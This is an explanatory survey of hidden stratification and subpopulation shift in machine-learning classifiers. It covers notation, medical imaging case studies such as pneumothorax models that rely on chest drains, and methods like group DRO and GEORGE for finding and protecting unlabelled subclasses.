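# Hidden Stratification and Subpopulation Shift: When a Learned Label Covers Unseen Subclasses

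## Coarse labels, subclasses and the ways their mix can change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "normal" or "abnormal" for an X-ray. Developers usually build one by collecting examples, attaching the right category name (the label) to each, and letting a learning algorithm adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Each label usually covers several finer kinds. "Dog" includes poodles, terriers and many other breeds. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that "lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours, some central and some peripheral. The broad category that the classifier learns to predict is a superclass, and the finer kinds within it are subclasses,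 whether or not anyone has labelled them.

Coarse labels create two problems. First, a classifier can do well on a superclass overall but badly on one of its subclasses, and this goes unnoticed because nobody recorded which examples belonged to the subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this hidden stratification. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that classifies skin lesions well overall but consistently labels a rare, dangerous kind as benign. Second, the subclasses that appear in use can differ, in kind or in proportion, from those in the training examples, which is called subpopulation shift.

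### Notation

Let x stand for an input, z for its subclass and y for its superclass. Sohoni and colleagues assume that every example has a subclass, which may be hidden, and that the subclass determines the superclass. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, write this relationship as a function, y = g(z). For example, g(poodle) and g(terrier) both equal dog, so the label "dog" alone does not identify the breed.

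The classifier f receives only the input x and predicts the superclass, f(x). The prediction is correct when f(x) = g(z), so a model that cannot distinguish a poodle from a terrier makes no error as long as it labels both as dogs.

Colour, size or setting can split a superclass into subclasses, just as breed can, so "dog on a leash" and "dog off the leash" are both subclasses. The term needs some limit, since one can always group a model's errors after the fact and call the group a subclass. Sohoni and colleagues assume that subclasses are meaningful groups with some structure of their own. The notation also requires each subclass to belong to exactly one superclass, which fits poodles better than crosses between dogs and wolves.

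### Unlabelled, re-weighted and unseen subclasses

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of tests for image classifiers, measures whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when the only dogs it was trained on were poodles and terriers. Suppose 95% of those training dogs were terriers and 5% were poodles, and every photograph was labelled only "dog".

If the model is then used on new photographs with the same 95:5 mix, there is no subpopulation shift. It may still do much worse on poodles than on terriers, and its owners cannot see this hidden stratification without breed labels.

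Now suppose a poodle-grooming salon adopts the model, and half of the salon's dogs are poodles. The breeds and the meaning of "dog" are the same as before, but the frequencies of the breeds have changed. A weakness on poodles now affects half of the dogs instead of one in twenty.

Suppose the model is then given a photograph of a Dalmatian. The training data contained no Dalmatians under any label, so relabelling the old photographs would not help. This is unseen-subclass shift, the extreme case of subpopulation shift.

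One formula covers all of this. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat data as a mixture of groups, each with a fixed distribution of its own and a weight. With subclasses as the groups, and q(z) for the share of examples that come from subclass z:

P(train) = Σ q_train(z) · P(z)  and  P(test) = Σ q_test(z) · P(z)

Hidden stratification can occur even when the subclass weights are identical in training and test data. In a frequency change, the weights differ, but every subclass in the test data has a positive weight in training. An unseen subclass z has q_train(z) = 0 and q_test(z) > 0.

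Papers define "subpopulation shift" differently. Koh and colleagues reserve the term for groups that all occur in training, and use "domain generalization" for new groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use "subpopulation shift" for both, and count groups with no training data as one of four basic types of shift. The term has that wider meaning here. The boundary is also less sharp in practice than in the formula, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because a group can be present in training but very rare. Three Dalmatians among ten thousand dogs will probably teach a model very little about Dalmatians, although someone could still find those three pictures and check them.

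An unseen subclass also differs from an input that belongs to no known category. A classifier of dogs and cats should reject a photograph of a teapot because neither label is correct, but it should label the Dalmatian "dog". Su and colleagues stress this difference from ordinary out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs outside every known category.

### Overall accuracy is a weighted average

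Let a(z) be the model's accuracy on subclass z, meaning the share of its members for which f(x) = g(z). Overall accuracy is then the sum of q(z) · a(z) over all subclasses, so each subclass counts in proportion to how common it is.

Say the model is right on 98% of terriers and 50% of poodles. With the original mix its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.931 + 0.025 = 0.956

which most people would call a good score. Among a thousand dogs the model makes 44 errors, and 25 of them fall on the 50 poodles. Had it failed on every single poodle, the score would still have been 0.931. The average also gives a developer little reason to care: raising poodle accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 adds half a percentage point, and so does raising terrier accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.985.

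At the salon, with the two breeds equally common, the same model scores

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.74

The model has not changed. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term adjusted accuracy for this second figure, the accuracy on a test set in which all groups are equally common. The calculation assumes that group proportions may change while the distribution within each group stays fixed, an assumption stated in *ProME* (2026), a paper on training for robustness across groups. If the salon's poodles are freshly clipped and the training poodles were shaggy, a(poodle) may also change, and then re-weighting the old accuracies will give the wrong answer.

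Changing the mix in the training data, by contrast, alters the model and so the accuracies themselves. Unbalanced training mixes can do about as well as equal shares. In a simplified mathematical model with four groups, Pan and colleagues found that perfectly balanced training gave an adjusted accuracy of 0.921, and that a tenth of the training mixes they tried, many of them unbalanced, reached at least 0.918. An uneven training mix does not by itself show that a model will neglect the rarer groups, so accuracy has to be measured on each group.

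The usual measure is worst-subclass accuracy, the smallest of the a(z), which is 0.50 in the example under either mix. Computing it requires subclass labels on the test data, which are often missing. Where group labels exist, the differences between groups can be large. Koh and colleagues report that a model classifying land use in satellite images was 55.3% accurate for the Americas and 32.8% accurate for Africa. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists the problem among the field's recurring failures. It describes models with strong overall results that make substantial errors on rare or aggressive variants, which are often found only by auditing each subgroup separately.

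No such audit of the existing data can show how a model performs on Dalmatians if the data contain none. Developers normally hold back some labelled examples, the validation set, to choose between models and settings. If neither the training set nor the validation set contains a Dalmatian, the subclass has zero weight in both scores, so a(Dalmatian) could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing either. Two models with identical validation results might therefore differ completely on Dalmatians. Inferring anything about Dalmatians from a validation score requires an assumption about how closely they resemble the dogs already tested, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

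### How such a model learns, and how sure it is

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The developer picks a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the label, and the algorithm searches for the model with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example has the same weight, so the poodles supply 5% of the terms in the sum and the Dalmatians supply none. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, justified the principle by setting out conditions under which a small average loss in training implies a small expected loss on new cases. He assumed that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee therefore covers only the average loss on new dogs, and it no longer holds when the mix of breeds changes.

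Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers of simple numerical operations. The numbers in the last layer before the output are the network's representation of the input, and they give the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The output layer divides that space into regions, one for each label. A Dalmatian gets the label of whichever region its point falls in, even though the training data contained no Dalmatians.

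It may land on the wrong side because the network relies on something other than dogs. A spurious correlate is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the standard example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by pasture and camels by desert, and then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. In statistics "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, by whether it generalises, by whether a person would use it, or by the harm it might do. Deciding whether a feature is part of what a label means is therefore partly a judgement about what the developer wanted.

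The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's reliance on that correlation. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not by itself penalize shortcuts. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove for a class of regression models that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. A spurious correlate also divides a superclass into members that have the feature and members that lack it. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs did far worse on scans without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition.

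Besides a label, a classifier usually outputs a confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

Calibration is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Imagine that the dog model reports a confidence of 0.956 for every photograph. It is perfectly calibrated on the original mix, where it is right 95.6% of the time. It is right only 50% of the time on poodles and 74% of the time at the salon, but its reported confidence is still 0.956. The old figures can't be used to judge whether that confidence is justified for the Dalmatian.

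### Values attached to labels

A classifier is usually part of a larger system that acts on its labels. For example, a delivery robot might keep two metres away from anything labelled "dog", or a hospital might move every scan labelled "abnormal" to the front of the queue. An attached value is a reward, penalty, permission or prohibition that a system applies to whatever it classifies under a given label. If v(y) is the value attached to label y, the system in effect applies v(f(x)), the value of the label that the classifier assigned. The true superclass g(z) affects the outcome only to the extent that the classifier identifies it correctly.

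Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe how this can go wrong in *Inverse Reward Design*. An engineer trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, then uses its outputs to reward a robot for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot meets lava, the classifier produces a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive straight in. Lava is neither grass nor dirt, so this case is closer to the teapot than to the Dalmatian, but the label affects the reward in the same way in both cases.

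De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the general form of the problem. His agent has a goal defined in an old model of the world and then adopts a new model. To keep the goal, it needs to map the new states back to the old ones, and it gives each new state the value of the old state it maps to. In his toy example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His procedure maps the new right-hand end to the old one, so the goal survives. De Blanc chose his map to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. When a classifier encounters a new subclass, f serves as the map, but its outputs for that subclass are a by-product of training on other data.

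An example from a new subclass therefore receives the value attached to y only when the classifier labels it y. If a system acts on every label, the share of Dalmatians that receive the "dog" value is a(Dalmatian), and the rest receive the value attached to whatever other label the classifier gives them. Some systems hand uncertain cases to a person, as Guo and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis. In those systems, the model's confidence on the new subclass matters as much as its accuracy.

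Accuracy figures cannot settle whether the subclass ought to receive the value. Suppose a railway allows dogs in its carriages, and whoever made the rule had poodles and terriers in mind. A classifier that labels a Great Dane "dog" is correct, but the railway may still not want a Great Dane in the carriage.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a more drastic example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably came with it. A police AI trained on that definition would wrongly arrest heart-transplant surgeons, even if it detected stopped hearts without error. Transplant surgery stops the heart without causing permanent unresponsiveness or brain decay, and the prohibition on killing is about those features.

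The original examples are not enough to decide how a value should extend to such cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that two reward functions which would lead to the same behaviour in training should count as equally likely to be what the designer meant, whichever one the designer wrote down. For example, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it are indistinguishable where there is no lava. *reward splintering for ai design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes also using preferences about how to extend preferences, such as consistency, simplicity and conservatism. Its author accepts that these may still leave several possible extensions, and advises acting on a cautious mixture of them in that case.

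## Medical imaging models that miss unlabelled subtypes

Medical scans suit the study of hidden stratification because a specialist can later identify the kind of fracture or lung disease in an old scan. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for three collections of X-rays. They released the medical results in 2019 and added experiments on everyday photographs in the 2020 conference version. Every subclass they examined was present in the training data under a coarse label, so their results don't show how models handle subclasses absent from training.

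### Three ways to find a hidden subclass

In schema completion, the most thorough method, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance, labels the test examples with it, and scores the model on each subclass. The method misses any subclass the expert forgot, and labelling everything that might matter takes a lot of time. The list also goes out of date when a new treatment changes how scans look or a new disease appears.

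In error auditing, a reviewer examines the model's mistakes and looks for a type of case that appears among them too often. Only the suspected subclass then needs labels. But the pattern is hard to notice when the subclass is rare. If a test set contains three examples of a dangerous tumour and the model misses all three, the misses may look like unrelated errors.

In algorithmic measurement, a program groups test examples with similar representations, and a person inspects any group with a high error rate. This saves labour, but it can find only subclasses that the representation separates. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training leads networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, which may include the differences between hidden subclasses.

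### Photographs with known subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied the effect in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs whose subclasses are already known. Its 20 superclasses each contain five equally common subclasses. The researchers trained a network on the superclass labels only, then scored its superclass answers separately for each subclass. The worst subclass could score more than 30 percentage points below its superclass as a whole.

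Dividing a test set into small groups will always produce some variation in scores between them. To see how much of the variance was due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass and scored the network again. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so about a third of the original variance could be chance.

They then changed the training data for one subclass at a time. When they removed 75% of the dolphins, accuracy on dolphins fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. Removing 75% of the mountains lowered accuracy on mountains from 0.90 to 0.71 and on their superclass from 0.87 to 0.82. In another run, they kept all the pictures but gave a quarter of those in the chosen subclass a wrong superclass label. Accuracy fell by 5 points on dolphins and 17 on mountains. They did not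 test removing all the dolphins from the training data.

### Hip fractures, worn joints and chest drains

The medical results use two measures, sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, so a model with a sensitivity of 0.98 misses 2 fractures in 100. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a scan. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

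The first dataset consists of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A network that some of the same researchers had trained to find hip fractures reached an AUC of 0.994 on these images. Its sensitivity was 0.981 over all 643 fractures, 0.911 on the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone), and 0.900 on the 38 that Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, had marked as subtle. The network missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of those were cervical, although only an eighth of all the fractures were cervical.

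These differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not. At a much more permissive threshold, which would wrongly flag half of the hips without a fracture, sensitivity on cervical fractures rose to 1.00. So the model's weakness on that subclass depends partly on where the developers set the threshold.

MURA, the second dataset, is a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". "Abnormal" covers fractures, metal implants, bone tumours and degenerative joint disease. The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 on scans with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative disease. One possible explanation is that the radiologists who assigned the training labels during their ordinary work had marked only 60% of the scans with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared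 with 92% of those with fractures.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient, and they doubt that a model missing worn joints would do harm. If a hospital used the model to move "abnormal" scans to the front of its queue, many scans showing worn joints would not be moved up, much as radiologists had left many worn joints out of their reports. The coarse label already reflected the radiologists' judgement about which abnormalities were worth mentioning.

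In the third dataset, CXR-14, the poor result was on the subclass that mattered most. The dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewing an existing model's errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test scans for drains. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the positive cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group.

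A chest drain treats pneumothorax, so a scan that shows one comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed and is in much less danger. Patients without a drain most need an alarm, because the condition can be fatal for them. Even at a threshold that would falsely flag half of the unaffected scans, the model missed 15% of the cases without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. If a hospital prioritised every scan the model labelled "pneumothorax", it would prioritise treated patients more reliably than untreated ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a developer could win approval for such a model on its overall score, and argue that regulators should first require careful testing for hidden stratification.

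A simple program could have pointed to the same problem. The researchers applied k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points, to the network's representations of the pneumothorax cases. They tried two to five groups and looked for a pair that differed strongly in error rate. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The method also worked for some photographs, with bears making up 36% of the high-error group of carnivores and 6% of the low-error group. It failed on MURA, where degenerative disease accounted for 12% of one group and 8% of the other, although it made up 43% of the abnormal cases overall.

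### Which causes the evidence supports

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons why a model might do badly on a subclass: the subclass is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing features are subtle, or it lacks a spurious correlate that the rest of the superclass has. The experiments on photographs give the clearest evidence for the first two, because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

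The medical evidence that models perform worse on rarer subclasses is mixed. The hip fracture model performed poorly on cervical fractures, which were uncommon, but had a higher sensitivity (0.957) on subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower on the thigh bone and were rarer still (29 cases). In MURA, performance was best on metal hardware, the least common of the three labelled subclasses, and worst on degenerative disease, the most common.

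The subtle hip fractures support the third cause, faint visual signs. Degenerative disease also has faint signs, but its labels were poor too, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in MURA. Metal is the opposite case because it is denser than anything else on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect it from few examples.

The evidence for spurious correlates comes from comparing cases with and without chest drains, but case difficulty confounds that comparison. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too. The model might have done worse on cases without a drain only because they were harder.

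Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested how well eight foundation models detected pneumothorax in a public dataset. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data so that they can be adapted to particular tasks. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new output layer. They looked separately at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, so that cases with and without a chest tube were of similar size. Among these, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 97% when a tube was present and from 44% to 58% when it was absent. The best model overall, Ark+, had an AUC of 0.964 on the full task but caught only 48% of the small cases without a tube.

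Li and colleagues also had the models outline the collapsed area. All of them did poorly, and they were not clearly better when a tube was present, so it is unlikely that the cases without a tube were simply harder to see. The estimates are rough, since only 138 small cases had no tube. Retraining the whole network raised sensitivity on these cases to 72% for MedImageInsight and 59% for Ark+, but the other six models showed no significant gain.

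The shortcut in that experiment could have come from the new output layer, because tubes appeared in 74% of the scans with pneumothorax in the dataset and only 11% of those without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing six models pretrained on images and text without adding a layer. Each model compared the scan with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there were no findings. Five of the six did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP, could not detect pneumothorax on another dataset, where its AUC was 0.45 (guessing gives 0.5). This study did not match the cases by pneumothorax size, so neither study is conclusive alone, but together they are strong evidence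 that pretrained models also rely on the drain.

The size of the effect remains uncertain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained new output layers on one of those six models using CXR-14. They found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028. They counted drains in 63% of the positive test cases, well below the earlier 80%. For scans without pneumothorax they used automatic drain labels, and three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain that the labels had missed. Such errors place scans with drains in the group without them, which could hide part of a gap.

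### A commercial system without the gap

Not every model has this weakness. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test studies. The program's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and neighbouring structures across the chest. The figures were 0.986 and 0.998 on scans without a drain. No subgroup came close to a drop of 0.05, which the researchers had set as the smallest that would matter clinically.

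Seah and colleagues attribute this to the detailed labels. When developers label drains separately, the subclass is no longer hidden, and the model can learn to distinguish the tube from the disease. The lowest AUC for simple pneumothorax, 0.968, was on patients who were lying down or half sitting, and position was the only tested feature without a label in training. They call this circumstantial evidence and note that a collapsed lung is harder to see in those positions anyway. They did not test the explanation directly by comparing the program with a version trained on fewer labels.

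The study also included only 65 simple and 39 tension cases without a drain, and its test scans came from the same population as its training scans. The vendor, Annalise.ai, funded the work, and nine of the eleven authors worked there as employees or on secondment. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no competing interests. Still, the result shows that a model can detect undrained pneumothoraces well, at least on scans similar to its training scans.

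### Results by disease subtype in 2025 and 2026

Breast screening allows a similar check, because pathologists classify the tumours it finds. Recent results do not show that AI is consistently weaker on the rarer types. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI missed 6 of 70 invasive ductal cancers, the most common type, and 2 of 15 invasive lobular cancers. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026), the AI did better on lobular cancers than on ductal ones. Among cancers that the AI, the radiologists or both had detected, the AI found 16 of 17 lobular cancers and 150 of 177 invasive ductal ones, while radiologists found only 9 of the lobular ones. The lobular counts are too small to support firm conclusions, since one more miss among 15 cancers lowers sensitivity by nearly 7 percentage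 points.

Larger studies have the same problem once they divide their patients into subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used data on 45,602 women and reported no notable differences between AI and human second readers in its subgroups, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) concludes that evidence by subgroup is still inadequate, and recommends large archives of past scans because prospective studies are usually too small.

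Subtle cases remain a more regular problem. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (2025), the most sensitive way of combining AI with radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.957 for liver lesions larger than 1 cm and 0.833 for smaller ones. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), which used CT scans to confirm each finding, reports good results for conspicuous problems such as pneumothorax and fractures, but lower sensitivity for subtle or diffuse ones.

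Foundation models still need to be tested on each subtype. The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* (2025) cites an AUC of 0.95 across nine common and seven rare cancers for Virchow, a model trained on 1.5 million tissue slides. A pooled figure like this can hide a poor result on one of the rare cancers. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) found good accuracy on common diseases such as lung adenocarcinoma and poor performance on rare and complex lesions. Outsiders without access to the training data cannot tell whether it contained few such lesions or none.

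Some evaluations are now designed to use the finer labels. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* (2025) assessed a normal/abnormal classifier by measuring the share of cases it flagged as abnormal for each of 18 conditions. Breakdowns by patient characteristics are a weaker substitute. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used automatic grouping to find sets of chest X-rays with accuracy below 60%, when most groups reached about 90%. Dividing the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex had not revealed these sets.

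## Why training for average accuracy neglects subclasses, and how hidden ones are found

Sohoni and colleagues explain hidden stratification with a model of how a labelled dataset is generated. Each example starts with a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each combination of their values is a subclass. The attributes determine a set of numerical features, with some random variation, and a fixed process turns the features into an image. The attributes also determine the coarse label, or superclass, but the label may depend on only some of them. In that case, the remaining attributes divide each superclass into unlabelled subclasses.

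One example is Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird photographs labeled "land bird" or "water bird" regardless of the background. In training, 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land, so water birds on land form a rare subclass without a label of its own.

The model also assumes that the random variation follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so each subclass forms a single cloud of points in feature space.

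### Hardness and imbalance

A classifier may do badly on a subclass because its members look like members of another superclass. If some harmless moles look exactly like melanomas in a photograph, no classifier can label both correctly. Sohoni and colleagues define the inherent hardness of a task as the lowest worst-subclass error that any model of a given type can reach. Changing the training procedure or collecting more data of the same kind cannot lower this limit. Developers can lower it only by using a more flexible type of model or adding information to the inputs, such as a second view of the mole.

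The other cause is imbalance. A subclass may be easy to classify in principle but so rare that errors on it barely affect the average. Developers can correct this if they know which examples belong to the subclass.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four causes. Faint visual signs belong mostly to hardness, while rarity and the lack of a spurious correlate belong to imbalance. The model does not cover the fourth cause, poor labels, because it assumes that the subclass always determines the label. Radiologists had often marked the worn joints as normal, so the remedy there would be to correct the labels.

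### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training, or ERM, minimizes the average loss over all n examples:

minimize over f: (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) computes the average separately for each group c, using its n_c examples, and minimizes the largest of these averages:

minimize over f: max over c of (1/n_c) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing only over examples in group c

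Suppose that, on the training set of 95% terriers and 5% poodles, one model has an average loss of 0.10 on terriers and 1.00 on poodles, and another has 0.15 on terriers and 0.50 on poodles. The overall averages are 0.145 and 0.1675, so the first model is better under ERM. Under group DRO, which uses the worst subclass loss, the second is better, with 0.50 against 1.00.

Yang and colleagues note that minimizing the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimizing the loss under the least favourable mix of the groups. Training this way therefore guards against the mix at the poodle salon, or any other proportion of poodles and terriers. The guarantee covers only the groups whose losses are compared to find the worst one.

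### A rare subclass on the wrong side of the line

Sohoni and colleagues prove that the two objectives can lead to opposite results. Their example has two features, v₁ and v₂, and two labels, +1 and −1. Each superclass contains a common subclass and a rare one, with the rare one making up a fraction α of the superclass. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive. The table gives each subclass's centre and the total at that centre under the weights that each method approaches as α shrinks.

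| Subclass | Centre (v₁, v₂) | ERM: v₁ + v₂ | Group DRO: −v₁ + 4v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, label +1 | (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Rare, label +1 | (−4, 2) | −2 | 12 |
| Common, label −1 | (−4, −4) | −8 | −12 |
| Rare, label −1 | (4, −2) | 2 | −12 |

The second feature alone would classify all four centres correctly. The first is a spurious correlate, with the same sign as the label in the common subclasses and the opposite sign in the rare ones. ERM still uses it because the common subclasses dominate the average, and weighting the two features equally places those subclasses as far as possible from the dividing line.

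The spread of each cloud also shrinks with α, so nearly all of a rare subclass ends up on the same side as its centre. ERM's accuracy on the rare subclasses therefore falls towards zero in proportion to α, while group DRO's worst-subclass accuracy approaches one. ERM's overall accuracy also approaches one, since it fails only on a vanishing share of the data. The proof covers linear models trained with a limit on the size of the weights, so it shows that ERM can fail this badly, but not how often real networks do.

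### Why errors help to locate a subclass

Group DRO requires group labels, which hidden subclasses lack. Sohoni and colleagues argue that a subclass with a higher error rate must still be partly separable from the rest of its superclass in the classifier's representation. The classifier's prediction depends only on that representation, so two subclasses with the same distribution in it would have the same accuracy. If their accuracies differ, a larger share of one subclass lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

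In their example, a superclass has two equally large subclasses, and a model is right on 90% of the first and 60% of the second. If the superclass is divided into correct and incorrect answers, the first subclass makes up 60% of the correct answers (0.9/1.5), and the second makes up 80% of the errors (0.4/0.5). This separates the subclasses crudely, but much better than guessing would.

Errors can be even more informative about a rare subclass. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, consider a model whose predictions follow the background in 98% of cases, on data where the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Birds on the wrong background make up only 5% of the data but 0.049/(0.019 + 0.049), or about 72%, of the errors. Their method repeatedly sends misclassified training examples down a separate branch of the network. In tests,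 82% of land birds on water ended up in the branches for hard examples, but only 47% of one difficult group of harmless skin lesions did.

The argument does not apply to a subclass that the model already classifies as well as the others, and such a subclass may be impossible to separate. When the accuracy gap is small, the argument guarantees only partial separation.

### GEORGE: cluster first, then retrain

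Sohoni and colleagues built an algorithm, GEORGE, on this reasoning. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels with ERM.
2. Take the representation of every training example and reduce it to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the points within each superclass, and treat each cluster as an estimated subclass.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the best worst-cluster accuracy on the validation set.

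The third step, clustering, was the most delicate because standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subclasses that mattered. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than the number that scores best on a standard quality measure, then discards the extra ones that look spurious.

The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, on handwritten digits with most of the 8s removed, on celebrity photographs labelled by whether the person is blond (CelebA), and on skin lesions. They measured worst-subclass accuracy on the first three datasets and AUC on harmless lesions that had needed a biopsy for the fourth.

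| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE reduced the worst-subclass error by a relative 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subclass labels. On Waterbirds, for example, GEORGE reduced it from 36.7% to 23.8%. On the skin lesions, even the true subclass labels brought no improvement, which suggests that the worst subclass there was inherently hard to classify.

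The clusters matched the true subclasses only roughly. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA were men, and the cluster that best matched this subclass contained 88% of them, but they made up just 14% of the cluster. Clustering representations from a separate network, pretrained on a large collection of images, raised the men's share of the matching cluster to 93% and worst-subclass accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, that network's representations gave worse results than GEORGE's own.

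Clusters can also reveal poor subclass performance without any retraining. The ERM model for Waterbirds had an overall accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-cluster accuracy of 76.8%. The true worst-subclass accuracy was even lower, at 63.3%, but a developer who saw the cluster figure would know that something was wrong. Among the skin lesions, the clustering separated harmless lesions that had needed a biopsy from those that had not, a division the researchers had not set out to find.

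### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods for improving the worst group's accuracy, including ERM but not GEORGE, on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 settings and reran the best with three random seeds.

In the hardest and most realistic comparison, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, and methods that need groups used the superclasses instead. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for the best method, deep feature reweighting. This form of last-layer retraining freezes most of a network trained with ERM and fits a new linear output layer on balanced data.

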